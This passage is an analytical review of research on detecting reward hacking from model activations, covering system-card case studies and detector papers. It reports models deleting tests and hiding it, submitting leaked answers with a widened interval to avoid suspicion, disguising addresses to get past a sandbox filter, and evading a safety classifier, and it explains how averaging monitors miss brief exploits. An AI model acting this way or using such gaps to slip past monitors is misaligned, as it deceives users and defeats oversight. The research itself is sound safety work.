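Anthropic's study of what it calls answer thrashing, in which a model repeatedly writes a word or number other than the intended one, supports this concern. Averaged over 40 examples, negative emotions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" spiked at the first mistake, stayed high during the struggle, and returned to normal when the model recovered. The model usually goes on to complete its task or give the right answer, so the same rise and fall can accompany an ordinary recovery.

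In the second long run, the model had to answer a simple question with a command tool that returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" vector rose gradually, then fluctuated, as the model made 847 attempts and tried increasingly exotic ways to get a result. The model also described the attempts as desperate in its code comments. It ended the run by apologizing for being unable to answer, and the "sorry" vector rose as it drafted and redrafted the apology. A monitor that treated desperation as a sign of coming dishonesty would have been wrong for most of the run, which lasted more than 100,000 tokens.

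In other runs, Anthropic did see high activation of the desperation vector before reward hacking. The activation rose as the model repeatedly failed and dropped when it hacked the test. Anthropic had earlier observed a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it does not report how many runs showed this pattern, or how often the activation rose just as high without a hack.

These results also seem to conflict with the comparison of destructive sessions, where negative emotions were lower before the act. The two behaviours may have different causes. Anthropic suggests that negative emotions make the model stop and think, which helps it notice the risk of a destructive command. A model stuck on an impossible test may already have thought about it at length, and cheating may be one of the options it comes up with. If so, an alarm for desperation could give some warning of hacks on hard tasks,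 but would be less likely than usual to sound before a careless deletion.

The traces show timing only approximately because Anthropic plotted them as rolling averages, over 500 tokens for the first run and 2,000 for the second. Anthropic does not state whether each point averages the latest tokens or a window centred on that point. Suppose an activation jumps from 0 to 3 and the alarm threshold is 2. If each point averages the latest tokens, the curve reaches the threshold 334 tokens after the jump with the 500-token window and 1,334 tokens after it with the 2,000-token window. If the window is centred, the curve starts to rise 250 or 1,000 tokens before the jump. A live monitor could not use a centred window because it would need tokens that the model has not written yet.

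### When rule-breaking registers

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something unrelated, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. No concerning feature was active as it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. A "point of no return" feature fired when the model remarked that it now had the data. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval around it to make the result look less suspicious.

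In this case, the transgression signals appeared before the dishonest submission but not during the accident, so a monitor could have intervened before the model submitted. However, the model's visible reasoning also included the aim of making the interval look "tight but not implausibly tight", and anyone reading the text could have acted on that.

When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft fired. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, but by Anthropic's own account, the query really was an accident. The features may have been responding to the later decision to use the figure, or to text that resembled an excuse, whether or not it was true.

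In the case most like the invented run, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test that had previously passed, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. Although the prompt referred to a reward, the model's visible text never mentioned grading. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens. Some of these outputs appeared as the model considered the deletion, and others just afterwards, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". A feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired during the deletion, which would have been too late to give much warning.

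Anthropic found no sparse-autoencoder feature for awareness of the grader in this run. It trusts the verbalizer because of the number of tokens involved, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn such a feature. That may be right, but the two methods still gave different results on the same activations.

In a similar case, the model used macros after being told not to, then added an unused variable with a name falsely claiming that no macros had been used. The verbalizer described this as a trick to fool a checker, but only on the tokens that spelled out the false claim. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader influenced the model's behavior in either case.

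Transgression signals can also appear when the model seems to regard its action as legitimate. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave the setting out and tell the user to add it when starting the program. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, while the verbalizer produced "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". The classifier caught this second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion of a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

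In a more innocent example from a training run, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug. It emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered doing this, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing activated. Anthropic worried that rewarding the run might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions, so the signal was useful to the people in charge of training, though it would probably have been a false alarm for reward hacking.

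### How the signals compare in timing

The earliest useful signal may come from another training run, in which the model searched the file system for anything related to the scoring of its task. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search, before the model reached the illicit subgoal of finding the files that specified the grading criteria. This corresponds to a point between turns 8 and 9 of the invented run. Anthropic does not describe what the model then did with the criteria.

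| Kind | Signal | Case | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Reward-discovery feature | Credential search | Grew stronger with partial successes |
| Progress | Excited verbalizer outputs | Permissions workaround | During planning, before the exploit ran |
| Progress | "Hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors | Unprovable inequality | After the switch to a trivial case, near the end |
| Failure | Persist-after-failure feature | Credential search | After each error of a certain type |
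| Failure | "Desperate" vector | Unprovable inequality | Before the switch, then fell with it |
| Failure | "Desperate" vector | Broken tool | Through most of the run, with no cheat |
| Transgression | Strategic-manipulation feature | Search for grading files | Before the model found the files |
| Transgression | Security-risk feature | Credential search | From the first inspection onward |
| Transgression | Cheating and privileged-information features | Leaked answer | After the leak, before the submission |
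| Transgression | Self-aware rule-breaking feature | Deleted test | During the deletion |

Failure signals can come earliest, since a model often gets stuck before it considers a workaround, but they are also the least specific. Progress signals come later, once a workaround starts to succeed. In the credential search and the permissions workaround, transgression signals were also active by then, so these cases do not show that a progress signal would have given an earlier warning than a transgression signal. A progress signal might still help confirm a transgression signal if a monitor looked for progress on something that also registers as rule-breaking.

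Anthropic shows which signals were active at which points in the text, but does not measure lead time, the number of tokens or turns between the first signal and the act. When monitoring training runs, it flagged a run if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. The flag applied to the whole run, and Anthropic does not report when the feature crossed that threshold, so it is unknown when a warning would have come.

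### What the choice of cases leaves out

The researchers found some of these runs by looking for training runs in which chosen features reached unusually high values, then examining the most concerning ones. They found the search for grading files and the emptied files this way. This method cannot show how many hacks set off no signal, because those runs would never have been flagged. Other cases were found through the model's bad behaviour, but that approach does not show how many harmless runs set off the same signals.

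Researchers who already know what happened in a run also have many features to choose from when they interpret it. If 200 features are active around a suspicious command, some are likely to have labels connected with secrecy, risk or persistence, and an analyst who knows about the command will notice those first. A fair test would choose the features beforehand and check them on runs whose outcome the analyst does not know.

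Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and regards a concept as well supported only when it recurs, especially over several tokens. Recurrence helps rule out random errors. But the verbalizer is itself a language model, and an activation taken mid-deletion carries information about the deletion. The verbalizer might therefore repeatedly describe worry about the consequences because it is plausible in that context, even if nothing like worry influenced the model.

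All of the white-box case studies used early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports no clear cover-ups from the final version, and clear cover-ups from earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. The recordings are therefore examples of what can happen inside such a model during an exploit, and are weak evidence of what is typical.

### Recordings from later models

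Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports a broader sample of runs. Researchers applied a verbalizer to 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of episodes, they found signs that the model was thinking about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. By a separate measure, which included episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, 0.5% showed signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

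Sampling 50 tokens catches persistent states much better than brief ones. If a state shows up on 10% of tokens, as in the deleted-test case, the chance of sampling it at least once is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. If it shows up on 0.1% of tokens, for instance while the model writes a single misleading line, the chance is only about 5%. The researchers thought the separate 5% figure for hidden grader awareness might be too low for this kind of reason, but they also doubted the accuracy of the classifier that judged the verbalizer's outputs. The figures count apparent states of the model and do not show how often those states came before a hack.

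Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 adds a partial check on the verbalizer. Using a related version of the model, researchers recorded how activations changed when a short neutral statement that the assistant was writing code also mentioned a grader. Activations from coding runs that the verbalizer had marked as grader-aware aligned more closely with this change than those from other runs in the same environments. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer was purely inventing the grader awareness, but both methods may be responding to tasks that look like tests, whatever the model does with that information.

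Two cases from Mythos 5 resemble the earlier ones. In the first, the model needed figures from a website, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access and the sandbox blocked its first request. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address to get past the filter. The verbalizer's output described the disguise as deliberate, which exposed the model's explanation as false. But that output came from the same tokens that contained the disguise, so it gave no advance warning.

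In the second case, a coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. The task did not prohibit this, so whether it was a hack is open to dispute, as with the chess engine in Hoang's experiment. The model's private reasoning referred to grading and to its decision to use the solution. When the model justified its choice, the verbalizer's output suggested an effort to make the work look like good engineering. The probe that had flagged the run was for boredom, which Anthropic describes as unexpected. The case illustrates how hard it is to choose signals in advance, because boredom is not an obvious warning of this behavior.

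In Mythos 5, failure signals also appeared without cheating. During a long optimisation task, the verbalizer repeatedly produced phrases about tiredness at the points where the model decided to wind down. In another run, where the model abandoned an exhaustive search after a single query, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was about to run out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained. Both runs ended early instead of leading to an exploit, so even a correct reading of internal strain would not show how the model will respond to it.

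In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi summarises findings about the model, including internal signs that it had invented user consent for destructive actions. In a separate check for deliberate underperformance, 16 of 18 suspicious transcripts turned out to show the model finding a way to score more points and declining to use it because that would be gaming the test. A model may need to represent a hack as a hack to refuse it, so a transgression feature that fires whenever the idea of hacking comes up could flag refusals as well as exploits.

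Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes some runs in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the verbalizer's output suggested that it had decided before the reasoning began. If so, activations could give an earlier warning by revealing the decision while the text still presents it as open. Anthropic gives no example, frequency or lead time for this pattern, and the runs came mostly from an early snapshot and had already been flagged as concerning.

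The same analysis found runs in which Mythos 5.1 took a consequential action the user had not asked for, while representing the user as having approved it. As in Hoang's chess games, a transgression signal might well be absent in such a run, but here the supposed permission comes from the model's own error rather than from unclear instructions.

The internal readings that cheema discussed for Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series, concern awareness of being tested. They do not show whether any signal comes before an exploit.

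### Sandbox and cyber tests

Sandbox escape tests would be a natural place to try out internal progress signals, because an escape usually takes several steps and its success is easy to check. Anthropic added such tests for Mythos 5.1, including tasks that the model could not complete without leaving its sandbox. The model sometimes tried to escape but never succeeded in these tests. It was about as likely to try as Opus 5 and much less likely than Mythos 5. Separately, an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

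*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates measure behaviour and don't show whether any internal signal came before the escapes. Mythos 5.2's lower rate also makes that question harder to study, since 1,000 scenarios would yield about 390 escapes by Mythos 5 but only 31 by Mythos 5.2.

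Another Anthropic test produces far more examples. Researchers gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions had been left somewhere in the project, and 70.1% of the time it used a leaked solution without telling the user. Comparing these runs with those in which it disclosed finding the solution could show whether the features from the leaked-answer case respond to dishonesty or just to having seen the answer. But Anthropic reports only behaviour for this test and for the sandbox scenarios, so neither set of results measures how well an internal signal would have worked as a warning.

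## Detectors that score reward hacking while the model is still writing

Anthropic's researchers interpreted their recordings afterward, but a detector has to apply a fixed rule while the model is writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) presents such a detector, built for three small open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B.

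Two versions of each model were made with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original ones. The control adapter was trained on Stanford Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The hack adapter was trained on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless-looking tasks whose example answers exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The detector was meant to identify from the activations which version was writing.

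### From a token to a verdict

The detector reads the last four layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder with 8,000 features first converts a token's activation into feature strengths. The detector then standardises each strength by subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 that fires at strength 5 gets the value 2. Next, principal component analysis replaces the 8,000 values with a much shorter list of weighted sums that keeps as much of the variation as possible. Finally, a logistic classifier turns this list into a probability:

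*p*(*t*, *ℓ*) = σ(*w*_ℓ · *z*(*t*, *ℓ*) + *b*_ℓ),

where *z*(*t*, *ℓ*) is the list for token *t* at layer *ℓ*, and *w*_ℓ and *b*_ℓ are the weights and constant that the classifier learned for that layer.

The verdict is an average of averages. If *T* is the set of tokens under review and *L* is the set of layers, then

*P*(hack) = (1/|*L*|) Σ_ℓ [(1/|*T*|) Σ_t *p*(*t*, *ℓ*)],

and the detector reports a hack if *P*(hack) is at least 0.5. When the model reasons before answering, *T* covers the reasoning. When it answers directly, *T* covers the whole answer.

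Suppose the model writes four tokens of reasoning, and one layer scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, for an average of 0.35. If the other three layers average 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, then *P*(hack) is also 0.35, and the detector reports no hack even though one layer scored the last token 0.9. If every layer instead scored the tokens 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, *P*(hack) would be 0.55 and the detector would report a hack, even though no token scored above 0.6.

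The rule therefore suits a state that lasts through the whole text and can miss a brief one. In turn 10 of the invented run, the agent writes only a few offending lines. If a monitor kept a running average, and 200 tokens scoring 0.1 each came before an exploit scoring 0.9 per token, the average would reach 0.5 only after 200 tokens of the exploit. By then the agent would probably have finished writing it.

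### Agreement with an outside judge

Wilhelm and colleagues also trained mixed adapters, drawing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples from School of Reward Hacks and the rest from Alpaca. They built the detector from only the control and hack adapters, not the mixed ones. The average score rose fairly steadily with the share of hacking data in Falcon and Llama, but levelled off at the higher shares in Qwen.

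GPT-4o labeled each answer as either gaming the scoring rule or attempting the task honestly, and these labels were treated as the truth when checking the detector's verdicts. The table gives the detector's F1 scores for direct answers.

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
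| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high F1 scores depend partly on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o labels 77% of an adapter's answers as hacks, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.77/1.77 = 0.87, about the same as many entries in the table. Wilhelm and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o found a hack, so the table cannot show whether the detector separates a model's hacks from the same model's honest answers.

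The perfect scores for the control adapters are also weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy than they seem. If neither the detector nor GPT-4o flagged anything, the F1 for hacks would be undefined, and a score of 1 would mean only that they agreed. The test sets may also have been small, since 0.868 appears three times in the table and two other values each appear twice.

### Early in the text or before the hack

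For the timing experiments, Wilhelm and colleagues had the models reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering, and averaged the scores in blocks of 64 tokens. Llama's score started high and gradually fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's score rose late when its training mixture contained 5% or 10% hacking data, and stayed roughly level when it contained more. Each model's pattern held across the different lengths of reasoning.

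Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that reward-hacking signals often emerge early, and that a monitor need not wait for the model to finish. But these curves measure time from the start of the text, not from the start of a hack, because nobody marked where the hacks began. The tasks also had no tool calls or illicit subgoals. The model wrote some reasoning and one answer, which was the exploit.

A score taken during the reasoning comes before the answer, so a company could use it to withhold the answer. The F1 scores in the table do not measure how well this would work because they come from direct answers, where the detector averages over the whole answer and classifies it only after the exploit is complete. In Qwen, even a monitor that scored the reasoning would not get the strongest signal until near the end of the reasoning.

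The score was also higher when some models reasoned than when they answered directly. The increase was largest for adapters trained with 5% or 10% hacking data, mainly in Llama and Falcon, and absent for the control adapters. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack, though they call the evidence correlational. Another weakness is that the comparison is between an average over reasoning tokens and an average over answer tokens, which the classifier may score differently.

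### What the classifier learned to recognise

The classifier's training labels record which adapter produced each activation, so every token from the hack adapter counts as an example of hacking, even punctuation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that such labels identify the model variant, not what it did in a given run. The training data doesn't show what changes when a model starts to cheat, so the classifier may have learned any lasting difference between the two adapters.

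Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic tends to leave traces of that topic in its activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals on the first five tokens of random web pages. The average difference in activations often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For instance, a model that had learned false facts about baking showed traces of cooking vocabulary. An AI investigator with access to these traces identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

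A trace of this kind could explain why Llama's score is high from the start, before the model has had time to plan a hack. It could also explain why the score rises with the share of hacking data, because mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. A real tendency to game the scoring would produce the same rise, so comparing the mixtures cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be to take one adapter trained on mixed data that hacks on only some attempts, and check whether the detector scores its hacks higher than its honest answers to the same prompts.

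Recognising an adapter could still be useful to a company that receives a fine-tuned model from elsewhere and wants to know whether it was trained on examples of cheating. A slow-moving score might also help during training, where *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for a warning before hacking becomes visible. But such a detector would be little help in stopping a particular exploit during a run, because it would give the same answer in turn 2, when the agent is honestly repairing the parser, as in turn 9.

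### A hacking state and a hacking action

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), two of the three researchers, then tested the detector on agents in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They modified ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores, by adding actions that let the agent cheat. The agent could choose an easy grader, claim that the task was complete, or inspect its score. Cheating was directly visible in the log, so labeling it did not depend on a judge or the detector.

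The table shows the results for Qwen. The last column gives the share of steps at which the agent chose the easy grader.

| Share of hacking data | Steps | Average hack score | Easy grader chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 609 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 609 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 609 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% (hack) | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.0% |

Wilhelm and Kao report an exploit rate of 45.0% for the 50% adapter, but they seem to have counted each choice of the easy grader twice, under two overlapping labels. Their data contain 184 exploits in 7,322 steps, which fits the lower rates in the table.

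The score is a poor guide to which model cheats most. The hack adapter has the highest score but chose the easy grader in only 1.0% of steps, while the 50% adapter did so more than 20 times as often. The 10% adapter has the lowest score but still cheated more than the control. The control's average of 0.495 is just below the detector's threshold of 0.5, so a company that kept this threshold when moving the detector from chat to agents might flag a large share of honest steps.

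The gap is even clearer in the other two models. Llama's hack adapter scored 0.751 on average and Falcon's scored 0.999, yet neither committed any explicit exploits. Falcon's control adapter did commit some, though its average score was 0.075.

Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score marks a latent disposition that may or may not lead to action, not an imminent exploit. They argue that the disposition stays hidden until the environment makes cheating possible. Opportunity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hack adapter and the 50% adapter worked in the same modified environment. The classifier may also be recognising the hack adapter by its trace rather than detecting a disposition, which would also produce high scores without exploits.

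Whether a monitor detects a state or an action determines when it raises an alarm. Suppose the agent in the invented run has a lasting disposition to cheat. A detector of that state would fire in turn 1 and keep firing through the honest repairs, so it would give plenty of notice but wouldn't show when to step in. A detector of the action would fire around turn 9 or 10, when there is something specific to block.

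### Predicting the agent's next step

To get closer to the action, Wilhelm and Kao used information from one step to predict what the agent would do at the next. They summarised the hack score over each step's reasoning by its average, its value at the last token, its average over the last fifth, its change from the early to the late part, and its slope over the last fifth. They also computed the same five summaries for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

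*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a choice between one token at 99% and another at 1% gives 0.06.

A third group of inputs described the context, such as the step number, the previous action and how many tokens of reasoning the agent was allowed. A logistic classifier combined these inputs to predict two kinds of next step. Bad actions, which included invalid moves and moves that set the task back, made up 53% of steps, and explicit exploits made up 2.5%.

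Because exploits are rare, Wilhelm and Kao prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of flagged steps that are real cases as the threshold varies. A random ranking scores the base rate, 0.025 for exploits, so they report the gain over that. They also report the share of cases a monitor would catch by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps, compared with 20% for random flagging.

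| Predicted next step | Information used | AUROC | AUPRC gain | Caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Hack score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | Score, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Hack score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Score, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

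In Wilhelm and Kao's results, the hack score alone has the best AUROC for exploits and catches the most of them. Adding entropy raises the AUPRC gain slightly, but adding context as well removes nearly all of that improvement. Their main conclusion, that entropy and context improve prediction, is true for bad actions, where the hack score alone catches no more than random flagging would. But many bad actions are just clumsy moves, and an uncertain model plausibly makes more of them.

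Even the exploit results depend partly on differences between adapters. The 50% adapter accounts for only 8% of the steps but about 137 of the 184 exploits, so a detector that recognised the adapter would get an inflated result, just as recognising easy and hard tasks inflated results in the studies of progress. Most alarms would also be false, since the riskiest 20% of steps (about 1,464) contain only about 125 exploits.

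One result avoids the problem because it covers only the 50% adapter. When the agent had a 32-token reasoning budget, summaries of the hack score predicted exploits at the next step with an AUROC of 0.834. This is the best evidence from either study that the score carries information about actions as well as about the model. However, it is based on 39 exploits and is the best result from several combinations of inputs and reasoning budgets.

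Nearly half of the next steps in that setting were exploits, so many of them must have followed another exploit. The score could therefore reflect an exploit already in progress. If so, it would help predict the second exploit in a run but not prevent the first. Wilhelm and Kao do not report results for first exploits alone.

The score showed no general rise in the steps before a risky action, and its pattern differed between adapters. This counts against any simple rule in which a rising score means an exploit is near.

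Their second environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop, where they tested only the combination of hack score and entropy. It predicted Llama's next purchase with an AUROC of 0.790. For bad purchases, the AUROC was only 0.649 for Llama, which made just 12, and 0.596 for Qwen, which made 30. These figures provide little evidence about reward hacking, because buying something is the normal way to finish the task and an agent may buy the wrong product by mistake.

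### Labelling what the agent did

Jiang and colleagues avoided the adapter problem by collecting honest and cheating runs from a single model, Qwen3-8B. The model had up to three turns of up to 600 tokens each to solve a programming problem. In some tasks it could edit the tests, while in others it could cheat only within its solution, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut. The dataset has 173,561 runs, and the main measure compares runs of the same problem.

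Most of the runs used prompts that encouraged cheating, which makes them easier to study but less natural. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs. Without retraining, the detectors still reached AUROCs of 0.97 or higher on the neutral-prompt runs, although these included only 37 shortcuts.

Detector performance depended heavily on the choice of training label. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise any attempted shortcut, and others to recognise only successful shortcuts, meaning those that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. On tasks with editable tests, activation-based detectors trained to recognise any attempt ranked attempts above honest runs with AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.998. Those trained to recognise only successful shortcuts reached 0.133 to 0.650, and most of them ranked attempts below honest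 runs, because most attempts had failed and these detectors had learned to give failed attempts low scores.

Jiang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model's code would pass the visible tests. Its AUROC was 0.981 for that task but 0.354, worse than chance, for detecting cheating. It tended to rank failed cheats below honest failures. An accurate measure of how close an agent is to passing can therefore be misleading about whether it is cheating, at least when many of its cheats fail.

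Their results also show the cost of averaging over a whole text. A detector that averaged the scores of all the tokens in the final turn had an AUROC of 0.974, while one that averaged only the eight highest scores reached 0.987. The second detector also gives a brief exploit more weight, and it can update its score as the model writes. Jiang and colleagues ran it on unfinished final turns:

| Share of final turn written | All tasks | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
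|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

These figures come closer to early detection than the Wilhelm results, because the labels describe behaviour and the comparisons are made within the same problem. But the detector may be recognising a shortcut that the model has already written. In runs with several turns, the model may also have cheated in an earlier turn that is still in its context. Jiang and colleagues say they did not measure lead time before the shortcut begins.

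Cutting each turn at a percentage of its final length can again inflate the results, because turns in which the model cheats tend to be shorter on tasks with editable tests. Ranking those runs by shortness alone gives an AUROC of 0.784.

The detector also did much worse outside its own environment. Its AUROC fell to 0.634 on a different set of programming tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat, although another version that learned how much weight to give each token reached 0.917. A company could not assume that a detector that works in one environment would give early warnings in another.

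### Labelling individual tokens

To tell whether a signal comes before a hack, researchers need to know where in the text the hack begins. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, had a language model mark the passages in which a coding model committed to an exploit, and used fixed rules to find exploit code in its answers. The coding model was a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Its prompt described three loopholes in the test software and told it not to use them.

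Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their detector before looking at this model's activations. Another language model wrote 1,035 examples of reasoning and answers in which it used an exploit, considered and rejected one, or solved the problem without mentioning any. They fed these texts through the original GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated, and recorded its activations. Since one model supplied all the activations, the detector could not succeed by telling two fine-tuned models apart. Including rejected exploits also favored a detector that distinguished using an exploit from thinking about one.

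The detector is a small neural network that reads the history of activations at one layer and compresses it into 128 numbers. Applying σ to the first number gives the hack score for the current token. On 553 answers from the cheating model, the score separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. An alarm that went off after 20 tokens had scored above 0.7 caught all 278 hacked answers and also flagged 14 of the 275 others.

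Part of this success comes from excluding the hardest tokens from the AUROC. These are in passages where the model only considered a hack, and where a monitor would most need to distinguish considering a hack from committing to one. Several of the 14 false alarms were answers in which the model considered an exploit and rejected it. In another, the model committed to an exploit in its reasoning but never wrote an answer, so the alarm was arguably right. The prompt also named the loopholes, and the model often mentioned them openly, so a monitor reading the text could probably have caught many of the same hacks. In a simpler experiment on a very small model, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that plain checks of the output worked as well as probes.

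Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured timing with a second version of their network, trained without hacking labels. They grouped its internal states into 64 clusters and identified those that mostly occurred during hacking. For each token, they took the state's similarity to the nearest hacking cluster and subtracted its similarity to the nearest other cluster, so a token with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 would score +0.3. They then lined up the 278 hacked answers at the first token labelled as hacking and averaged the scores at each position before and after it.

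The average rose before the first label. It also rose in the 205 answers with at least 400 tokens before that label, so the rise does not come only from shorter answers entering the average. Later activations cannot have caused the rise, because the network uses only past tokens and the curve is not smoothed.

This is the most direct evidence so far that activations change before a hack, but the way the hacks were labelled may account for part of the lead time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that the text before the first label can already discuss the exploit. They also trim 10% from each end of a hacking passage before labelling it, so in a 300-token passage the first label may come 30 tokens after the model commits to the hack. The hacking clusters include some legitimate reasoning about how the tests compare outputs, which an honest programmer might also do in turn 8 of the invented run. The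 curve averages only hacked answers, so it does not show how often the same rise occurs in honest ones, or how many tokens of warning an alarm would give in a single run.

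## Warnings that appear during training, before hacking is common

A warning during training needs to come while hacking is still rare, but it does not need to catch any particular exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looks for such a warning in what a coding model learns about its tests before it regularly exploits them.

The models were trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests in pytest, a standard Python testing tool. A model could cheat in three known ways. It could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the test program early with a success code, or tamper with a configuration file that pytest loads. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the gold reward.

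### What the model learns about its tests

Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME for a learned ability with three components. Suppose a task asks for a sorting function, and the submitted answer returns an object that compares as equal to anything. A model with PRIME can judge that the answer does not sort, predict that the tests will accept it anyway, and explain how it passes.

They measured these components in three ways at many points in training. First, they used other language models to search for the components in the reasoning that the coding model wrote while solving problems. Second, they showed the coding model a fixed set of tasks with finished answers and asked whether each answer was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether some mechanism could let it pass the tests without solving the task. Third, they read the coding model's activations just before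 it replied to these questions.

Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a clear sign of the component. The judges agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 600 labels. The table shows the training step at which each component passed a fixed onset threshold.

| Component | Direct questions | Activations | Lead of direct questions over sustained hacking |
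|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 | 137 steps |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 | 117 steps |
| Explaining the exploit | 103 | 96 | 61 steps |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define its start as the first point when the hack rate was at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.

The earliest warnings are the least informative about hacking. A model learning to program should get better at judging whether an answer is correct even if its tests have no loopholes, and predicting what the tests accept is part of ordinary debugging. Only the exploit explanations are specific to cheating, and the model gives them in reply to a question that suggests a loophole might exist. They therefore show that the model can find the exploit in an answer it is given, but not that it would use one itself.

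About a third of the exploit explanations that the model gave under direct questioning were missing from its reasoning. In its reasoning at step 40, the model defended 82% of hacked answers as correct and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

### Forecasting the hack rate

For their forecasts, Beigi and colleagues combined the direct questions into one score:

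Φₜ = (hacked answers on which the model shows all three components at step *t*) / (all hacked answers in the fixed set).

If the set held 50 hacked answers and the model showed all three components on 10 of them, Φ would be 0.2. The score, averaged over training runs, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was 0.15, and about 20 steps away when it was about 0.55.

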